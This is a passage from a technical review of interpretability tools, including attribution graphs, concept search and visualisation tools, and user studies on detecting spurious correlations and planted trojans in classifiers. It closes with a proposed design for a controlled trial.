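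A mistake in Haiku is closer to a natural shortcut. The model has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default in conversations, and features for familiar names suppress them. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence that this led the model to invent an answer when asked to name a paper by a particular author, because it recognised the name but did not know the answer. Familiarity with a name often, but not always, goes with knowing facts about the person.

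### Coverage and faithfulness

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successful cases. Error nodes sometimes hide the explanation. For example, when a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capital letters, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal.

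Another problem is that the graphs hold attention patterns fixed and do not explain them. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to features marking B as correct, but did not show how the model had picked that option. If a model had learned to prefer the longest option, the graph might look much the same. Later in 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues introduced a way to explain attention patterns and add the explanations to the graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

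The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, so they would not show a "can't answer" feature that a familiar name has suppressed. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. This comparison works if the analyst already suspects that familiarity matters.

Even a complete graph might not be faithful, because the replacement model could reach the same output as the original model by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence between pairs of features in the graph with the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.72. In a broader test, changes to the replacement and original models had similar effects one layer later, but the differences grew substantially over further layers. Some checks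 on individual features are bound to succeed because of how the researchers set up the intervention, so Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

Feature labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues tested addition features on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and found that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling from example texts alone, such as confusing a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 with one for sums that end in 5. Features for gender or social class would be harder to label, because there is no complete set of cases to test them on.

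Lindsey and colleagues warn against exaggerating how ready the method is for safety audits. If a graph revealed no problem, they would treat that as only modest evidence that the model was safe, because the method could easily have missed a problem.

Other researchers can now run the method. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes the graphs, displays them in a browser and lets users change features to test an explanation. The website Neuronpedia hosts graphs for selected models, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training the replacement features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that handles pictures as well as text, but human experts still derive the final circuit from each graph.

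*DifFRACT* (2026) tests graphs of an image generator by switching off one feature at a time in the original model. It reports fidelity comparable to earlier results for a language model, although its 86 test targets came from its own case studies, not an independent sample. Such a test can show that the edges predict real effects, but not that an analyst would recognise a spurious correlation among them.

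### ConceptViz: starting from a concept

An analyst who suspects a particular cue can search for it directly. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for searching the features of Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model. Sparse autoencoders extract 16,384 features from each of the model's 26 layers, or about 426,000 in total. The user types a concept, and the tool compares it with short descriptions of the features, written by another language model. It recommends the layers with the most matches and maps each layer's features, placing those with similar descriptions close together.

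The user can then check whether a description is right. One view plots how strongly a feature responds to sample passages against how well those passages match its description. In an example about plants, one passage activated the feature strongly but matched its description poorly because it used "plant" to mean a factory. The feature was therefore responding partly to the word itself. This check can expose misleading descriptions, but the initial search still depends on the descriptions being accurate. If a feature responds to women but its description says "hospital staff", a search for "women" might miss it.

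For the final check, called steering, the tool adds the feature's direction to the model's activations:

new activations = old activations + strength × v_i

Increasing the plant feature made the model write more about plants when continuing a sentence about a garden, and suppressing it moved the text towards other subjects. This shows that the feature can influence the output, but not that the model relies on it for a particular task. A gender feature could make a model write about women even if a profession classifier built on that model ignored gender. To test whether the classifier uses gender as a shortcut, the analyst would have to suppress the feature and measure the change in the predicted profession.

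Li and colleagues tested ConceptViz with 12 computer science students who had taken part in research on language models. All knew something about sparse autoencoders, and three had experience in explainability research. After 20 minutes of training, they had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions". They spent another 20 minutes looking for at least one meaningful feature on a subject of their choice.

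The reported results are questionnaire ratings and interview comments. Average ratings ranged from 4.33 out of 5 for ease of learning to 4.67 for both the workflow and willingness to use the tool again. Steering scored 4.58. Li and colleagues do not report how many participants found a suitable feature, and they did not compare ConceptViz with another tool. The tasks did not require participants to find a flaw in the model, so the study shows that these students liked the tool, but not that it would help anyone discover a bias. Li and colleagues acknowledge that novices might find the tool harder to use, and that guided tasks may not represent real research.

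### One prompt and a whole dataset

An attribution graph covers the model's prediction of one token after one prompt, whereas BAGEL averages over all the images of a class and Summit counts connections across about 1,200 photographs. If an attribution graph shows that "she" made "nurse" more likely in one biography, the model might still not use pronouns in biographies that mention hospital shifts. Dataset bias is a pattern across many texts, so the analyst needs many graphs or a way to combine them.

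Reading graphs one at a time is slow. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can sometimes spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in one to two hours. Getting the overall picture for 200 biographies would take 200 to 400 hours, not counting follow-up experiments.

Counting features automatically across graphs is difficult because a concept may be split among many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature active for all 12. Gender could be split in the same way. If ten features each represented "she" in a different kind of sentence, every biography of a woman might involve one of them while no single feature appeared in more than 10% of the graphs. The analyst would have to group the features before counting, and the right groups can differ between prompts.

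Ameisen and colleagues also looked for connections that hold across prompts. The direct weight V between two features does not depend on the prompt, but many large weights join features that are never active together. They therefore multiply each weight by a measure of how active the source feature i is when the target feature j is active:

combined weight = V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

where E is the average over many texts. This removes many meaningless connections but brings correlations in the data back into the graph. A connection of 0.02 from a source with a weighted average activation of 10 scores 0.2, twice as much as a connection of 0.5 from a source with an average of 0.2. If "she" and "nurse" often occur together in the texts, even a very small weight between their features can produce a prominent edge. Ameisen and colleagues note that the measure relies heavily on such co-occurrence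 and handles suppression poorly.

Marks and colleagues already built the SHIFT circuits over a dataset, summing each feature's effects within a biography and averaging them across biographies. But averaging can hide a shortcut if the data are balanced. Suppose the classifier's log-odds for "nurse" are 2 for a female nurse and 0 for a female professor, and removing "she" lowers both by 1. The loss, −ln P(correct profession), rises by 0.19 for the nurse and falls by 0.38 for the professor. Over equal numbers of each, the average change is only −0.10, although the classifier relies on "she" equally in both cases. An analyst could avoid this by averaging each group separately or by measuring the log-odds for "nurse" instead of the loss.

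Choosing which output to explain is harder for a language model that writes freely than for an image classifier. A classifier of wolves and huskies has one score for each class, and the analyst can explain that score. A language model asked for reference letters might call men "brilliant" and women "warm", or write shorter letters for women. The difference in wording could appear in the probabilities of a few adjectives, but the difference in length has no single token from which to trace a graph.

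## Do people find real flaws with these tools?

A graph can be accurate and still not help an analyst find flaws. The analyst has to notice one suspicious edge among many ordinary ones, and might have found the same flaw faster by scrolling through the images. Testing whether the tools help requires studies of people using them, and these studies differ widely in what they can show.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Graph tools that have it |
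|---|---|---|
| Walkthrough by the developers | The tool can display something that looks like a flaw | BAGEL (foxes, huskies and wolves), Summit (the tench) |
| Case study with an expert | A specialist can reach a diagnosis with the tool | CNNVis |
| Ratings | People like the tool or find its output sensible | Granular Concept Circuits |
| Controlled task with a known flaw | How often people find the flaw, compared with people using something else | None of those described so far |

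The best controlled evidence on whether people find real flaws comes from tools that are not graphs, or only partly resemble them. Chorna and colleagues report no user study of BAGEL. The 244 workers who tested NeuroCartography did a task with right answers, but they judged only whether neurons belonged together. SHIFT comes closest to testing this with a graph, but the people who read its graph had planted the bias themselves.

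### ESCAPE: a plot of concepts and errors

*ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for finding why an image classifier makes mistakes. The tool shows the pictures as points on a map, with similar pictures close together and the errors highlighted. The user selects a region and sees its pictures sorted into four groups, such as cats classified as cats and cats classified as dogs. If many of the misclassified cats are on grass, the user can cut the pictures into segments, select those that show grass, and save them as a concept.

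ESCAPE averages the activations of these segments to get a direction v_c for the concept. It then compares this direction with the activations v_x of each picture:

association(x, c) = (v_x · v_c) / (|v_x| |v_c|)

The method adjusts for how strongly each picture is associated with other concepts, then adds up the scores for each class and subtracts one total from the other. The difference is a concept's horizontal position on a plot. Its vertical position shows how much the concept influences the errors, using a calculation similar to TCAV. A background that the network associates with dogs, and that makes it mistake cats for dogs, would be far from the centre on both axes. The plot has no graph edges, but it includes a comparison between classes and a measure of sensitivity, both of which BAGEL leaves out.

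Two experts in predictive modelling tried the tool on a classifier of cats and dogs. Ahn and colleagues had strengthened several associations in its training data by removing pictures that went against them. One expert looked at cats that the network had confidently called dogs, and noticed people and grass in the pictures. After checking the plot, he judged that grass was a background feature strongly biased towards dogs and chose to debias it. ESCAPE does this by removing the part of a picture's activations that lies along the concept's direction:

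new v_x = v_x − (v_x · v_c / |v_c|²) v_c

The expert applied this to 200 of the 413 candidate pictures, because the benefit seemed to level off there. In a separate experiment, Ahn and colleagues found that debiasing 200 pictures for grass raised the classifier's accuracy from 91.8% to 93.2%, while treating 200 random pictures lowered it to 91.5%. The expert's choice was therefore sensible. But these are overall accuracies, and accuracy on cats in grass matters most for this flaw.

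The other expert suspected that the network associated cages with cats, which was one of the strengthened associations. The pictures that ESCAPE ranked highest for "cage" also showed tiles, leashes, walls and rugs, so the network seemed to be responding to grids and stripes in general. He could see this only because the tool displayed the pictures behind the concept, rather than just a graph node labelled "cage".

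### Did ESCAPE users find more biases?

Ahn and colleagues also ran a controlled study with 22 people who had experience in machine learning or statistics. Eleven used ESCAPE, and the other eleven used a simpler tool with a table of right and wrong predictions and a list of pictures, each labelled with its true class, its predicted class and the network's confidence. Each session lasted an hour, including a 15-minute introduction. Participants had to assess the errors, look for associations between classes and concepts they came up with themselves, rank a given set of concepts, and choose one to debias.

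| Strengthened association | Found with ESCAPE | Found with the simpler tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cages and cats | 8 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Grass and dogs | 7 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| People and dogs | 6 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Red or pink objects and cats | 1 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Jeans or sky blue and dogs | 0 of 11 | 1 of 11 |

On average, ESCAPE users found 2 of the 5 associations and the others found 0.7. With groups this small, the differences are uncertain. If the tools were equally good, a gap as large as the one observed would occur about 3% of the time for cages, 2% for grass and 67% for people (Fisher's exact test). The first two results are encouraging, although neither would pass a strict correction for five comparisons. Both groups nearly always missed the last two associations, which were also the weakest.

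ESCAPE users rated their tool 4.91 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.8 in the other group. Their average rating for ease of use was slightly lower than the other group's, at 4.08 against 4.4, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Ahn and colleagues report a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.39. If these figures describe the ESCAPE group, its users raised about seven false alarms alongside their 22 correct answers. The study doesn't give separate figures for the simpler tool, so we can't tell whether ESCAPE users were more accurate or just named more concepts.

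The study also had no unbiased network for comparison. Participants often reasoned from common sense, for example about whether dogs spend more time outdoors than cats. Someone who guessed "grass and dogs" without examining the network would have scored a hit. If the study had included a second network that did not rely on grass, the same guess about that network would have counted as a false alarm.

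ESCAPE's users formed most of their hypotheses from the map of pictures and the view that sorts pictures into four groups. Eight of the eleven people with the simpler tool also compared groups of pictures, though it had no view designed for this. This suggests that much of ESCAPE's advantage came from making pictures easy to compare. But some participants valued the plot for checking an idea they already had, and a graph of concepts might have the same use.

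### ConceptExplainer: links between classes

*ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) looks more like a graph and is designed for non-experts in deep learning. It uses ACE to find concepts in 50 pictures from each class, and TCAV to measure their influence on the class. This produced 1,211 concepts from 143 ImageNet classes. The tool groups similar concepts across classes, displays the classes side by side, and draws a line between classes that share a group. A line between "husky" and "wolf" might represent white fur or a snowy background.

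Huang and colleagues tested the tool with nine graduate students in computer science and one data analyst, none of whom had expertise in deep learning. Participants examined the concepts of two classes, compared two classes that the network often confused, and described what seven kinds of vehicle had in common. They then explored freely for at least ten minutes. Sessions averaged 86 minutes.

Participants could interpret the links. One recognised the first link between two breeds of sled dog as white fur, and another found that the network's vehicle classes shared outlines, tyres and windows. Participants mostly rated the tool near the top of a seven-point scale. The study had no planted flaw or comparison tool, so it can't show whether the links helped participants find problems they would otherwise have missed.

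Two participants found a real flaw without being asked to look for it. ImageNet has a class called "tiger cat", a striped domestic cat, and some of its pictures show tigers. One participant noticed this from the pictures. Another wondered why a concept for "tiger cat" showed tiger stripes, then found the tigers in the pictures. The flaw is a labelling error rather than a spurious correlation, and Huang and colleagues already knew about it, since they use it in their own walkthrough. Even so, participants finding it is a better result than a high rating.

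Other parts of the display were confusing. Some concepts had no recognisable theme, and participants got stuck trying to make sense of them. Four participants had trouble matching concepts to the segments in a picture. Three were puzzled by individual cases, such as pictures of cabs that the network classified correctly even though every concept appeared to count against that classification. Another participant saw background patches at the top of a class's list and thought this made no sense. The network could have been using the background as a shortcut, but the study did not test the network for this.

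Huang and colleagues also held sessions with three doctoral students with at least three years of AI research experience. The students found the tool easy to understand after an explanation. One wanted it to show more clearly which concepts the network uses to tell classes apart, a request that would apply equally to BAGEL.

### Wolves, huskies and the value of an explanation

Controlled experiments on other kinds of explanation give a better idea of whether people notice shortcuts. In one, the researchers who introduced LIME used the classifier that relied on snow to tell wolves from huskies. They showed ten pictures with the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier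 and how they thought it worked, both before and after seeing LIME's explanations, which showed the parts of each picture that influenced the prediction.

| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, since the number of students who mentioned snow more than doubled. But 12 students had already thought of snow from just ten pictures and the classifier's predictions. The same students also answered both times, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. A control group that saw the pictures again without explanations would have shown how much. The experiment also didn't include a classifier that ignored snow, so we can't tell whether the explanations would have made students distrust a good classifier.

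Another experiment by the same researchers used a flaw they had not planted. A text classifier trained to separate online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism had learned to rely on message headers and authors' names. It was right on 94.0% of ordinary test posts but only 57.3% of religious and atheist web pages from elsewhere. A second version, trained after the researchers removed many of these words, scored 88.6% on the test posts and 69.0% on the web pages, so choosing by test accuracy would have favoured the classifier that did worse on outside pages.

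Online workers without expertise in machine learning saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, with six posts and up to six influential words for each. Most correctly chose the second version as the one that would do better in the real world. In a further experiment, workers improved the worse classifier by marking words that seemed irrelevant, without being told which words were the problem. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average. The task suited them, however, because anyone could read the words in the explanations and see that an author's name is irrelevant to an argument about religion.

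### What changes when people know what to look for?

Flaws are harder to find in image models. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* includes a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They assessed dog-breed classifiers, some normal and some trained to rely on a planted signal. The planted signals in the paper are a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Some participants, chosen at random, received a warning about possible spurious signals.

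Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. SmoothGrad produces a heat map by adding random noise to copies of a picture and averaging the results. TCAV scores each concept. The third method lists the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

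| Explanation | No warning, normal classifier | No warning, flawed classifier | Warning, normal classifier | Warning, flawed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the flawed classifier, and only when given a warning. The researchers conclude that none of the methods was effective for participants who did not know about the signal.

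The tools look slightly better when judged by median ratings. Even without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV users rated the flawed classifier one point below the normal one, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. The explanations seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough for users to reject the flawed classifier. The warning then lowered the TCAV group's ratings of both classifiers by one point, perhaps because it made these participants stricter without making them better at telling the two apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

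There are also good reasons for a warning to improve people's judgement. A heat map can reveal a tag only if the picture contains one. Suppose a tag appears on 1% of a hospital's scans, and an analyst looks at heat maps for 20 scans picked at random. The chance that at least one has a tag is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

An analyst who suspects the tag can look directly at the scans that have it. TCAV users also have to name the tag as a concept. For the other, medically relevant concepts, the researchers found no significant difference in TCAV scores between normal networks and those that relied on a planted signal.

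An analyst who already suspects a particular shortcut also has fewer edges to judge. Suppose a graph has 50 edges, one of which reflects a shortcut, and each of the 49 harmless ones has a 5% chance of looking suspicious. An analyst who suspects that shortcut checks one edge, while anyone else must check all 50 and will be misled by about 2.5 harmless ones on average.

A heat map may highlight a tag that the network does not rely on, so even the right picture can mislead. The study measured how closely each heat map matched one that highlighted only the planted signal, using a visual similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. For dog pictures with a tag, SmoothGrad scored 0.76 on the flawed classifiers and 0.73 on the normal ones. A warned participant who looked for the tag would have seen it highlighted for both kinds of classifier.

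*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. Its subtitle claims that some explanations may be effective even when the spurious signal is unknown. The paper proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task, but its scores measure the explanations, not the people who read them. A person may not notice a measurable difference between a flawed network's explanations and a normal one's, or know that it matters.

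### Recognising twelve planted flaws

The largest of these experiments had 1,000 participants. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 flaws in an ImageNet classifier. Each flaw was a trojan, a deliberately trained association between a trigger and an unrelated class. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network classify a picture as a bullfrog. Four were visual styles applied to the whole picture, such as wood grain. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that made the network classify a picture as a cicada. These last four most resemble natural shortcuts, because the researchers only relabelled training pictures that already contained the object.

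The participants saw pictures from tools that generate or search for images that make the network give the wrong answer. These tools do not need test pictures that contain the trigger. For each flaw, participants had to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A different group of 100 people tested each of the nine methods, and another 100 saw the results of all nine together.

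No single method enabled people to identify the triggers more than half the time on average. Using all the methods together gave the best overall result, but its lead was not statistically significant. Nothing worked well for the visual styles. A score of 50% is also less impressive than it sounds. If people who did not recognise the trigger guessed at random, the share k who recognised it satisfies

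k + (1 − k) / 8 = 0.5

so k is only about 43%.

Casper and colleagues doubled the activation of each neuron in the layer before the output, then generated an image for each of the ten neurons that most raised the score of the affected class. These images were less helpful than images generated for the class output. The researchers suggest that a trigger usually activates a pattern across many neurons, and that images of single neurons often show distracting features. An analyst who browses the nodes of a component graph like Summit's could have the same difficulty.

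The test was easier than a real audit in some respects. The participants knew there was a trigger and only had to recognise it, and Casper and colleagues point out that planted trojans tend to be unusually strong associations. But they warn that the results may depend on the wording of the survey and the choice of flaws, so a low score does not prove that a method is useless. The survey had no questions about a normal network, so it did not measure false alarms.

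### Do these results apply to graphs?

A class-concept graph avoids some of the problems with heat maps because it combines many pictures and names the concepts. In the text experiment, people without training readily spotted irrelevant words, so an analyst might spot "hospital tag" among medical findings just as easily.

But someone has to put "hospital tag" on the list of concepts first. The TCAV results suggest that, if the tag is missing from the list, a graph of the remaining concepts could look much the same for a normal network and a flawed one. This applies even more to BAGEL, which does not measure effects on the class score. Discovering concepts automatically would not reliably solve the problem. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* tested ACE's segmentation step, which ConceptExplainer also uses, on pictures with planted signals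 and found that it isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

A graph may also look more convincing than a blurry heat map, because a thick line to a clearly labelled node looks like an established fact, even if a probe has confused snow with white fur. We don't know whether people trust graphs too readily, and none of these experiments tested it.

Casper and colleagues' results apply most directly to individual nodes. A component graph adds connections, which could help an analyst recognise a pattern spread over several neurons. For example, Summit's node for hands holding a fish was easier to interpret because "person" and "scales" fed into it. But a full graph shows far more than ten neurons, so it could also contain more distractions. Only a trial with graphs can show which effect is larger.

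The controlled experiments described here date from 2016 to 2023. The more recent studies of ConceptViz and Granular Concept Circuits collected ratings and comments but did not measure whether people found flaws.

### Designing a decisive trial

A better trial would give participants several networks without telling them which ones are flawed or what the flaws are. Half the networks would rely on a planted signal, and the other half would be clean controls. As in the proposed benchmark of wolf and husky networks, the researchers would first check which networks rely on the signal. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* provides a suitable measure. It takes pictures that a network does not assign to the class linked with the signal, adds the signal, and counts how many switch to that class:

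spurious score = pictures that switch / pictures tested

The researchers called a network flawed if more than 85% switched and normal if fewer than 10% did. A new trial should also include networks between these two thresholds, because natural shortcuts are often weaker.

The flaws should vary in how easy they are to name. For example, the concept list could include snow but omit a watermark or a compression pattern. At least one flaw should have arisen naturally, like the headers in the religious posts. The participants should not have worked on the networks or the datasets. Every network should come with the same set of pictures, as in the wolf and husky benchmark.

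The choice of comparison matters most. ESCAPE users had both more information and a better display than the other group, so the study could not separate the two. A trial of graphs needs at least three groups:

- One group uses the graph.
- Another gets a plain table with exactly the same numbers, which it can sort and filter.
- The third gets only the pictures, with their true classes and the network's predictions.

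If the first two groups do equally well and both beat the third, the measurements are useful but drawing them as a graph adds nothing. All three groups should be able to open the pictures, since ESCAPE and ConceptExplainer users relied on them heavily.

For each network, participants would say whether it has a serious shortcut and, if so, describe it in their own words. Multiple-choice answers would give away the suspects. Judges who do not know which tool a participant used would then mark the descriptions, because someone might reject a flawed network for the wrong reason. A hit is a flawed network that the participant rejects, and a false alarm is a clean one. A standard measure from psychology combines the two rates:

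d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A participant who cannot tell flawed networks from clean ones has a d′ of zero, however often they report a flaw. The following results are invented.

| Group | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 70% | 40% | 0.78 |
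| Table of the same numbers | 60% | 20% | 1.09 |
| Pictures only | 30% | 15% | 0.51 |

People using the graph find the most flaws here, but people using the table are better at telling flawed networks from clean ones. The graph would have looked best in a study without clean networks.

The researchers could measure the effect of knowing what to look for by giving half of each group a hint, such as "check the background". They should give hints for clean networks too, so that a hint does not reveal which networks are flawed. If the graph helps only people who get a hint, it is useful for checking suspected flaws but not for discovering new ones.

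The trial would need many more people than the ESCAPE study. Suppose 60% of people find a flaw with one tool and 40% with another. If each person examines one flawed network, the trial would need about 97 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would need fewer people if each examined several networks, but the reduction would not be proportional to the number of networks, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

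Time should include the work of testing false leads. Suppose an analyst using the graph finds the real shortcut in 5 minutes but also finds six harmless ones. Testing each harmless one by editing pictures takes 20 minutes, which adds two hours. An analyst using the table who took 30 minutes to find the shortcut, and had only one false lead to test, would finish in less than half the time.
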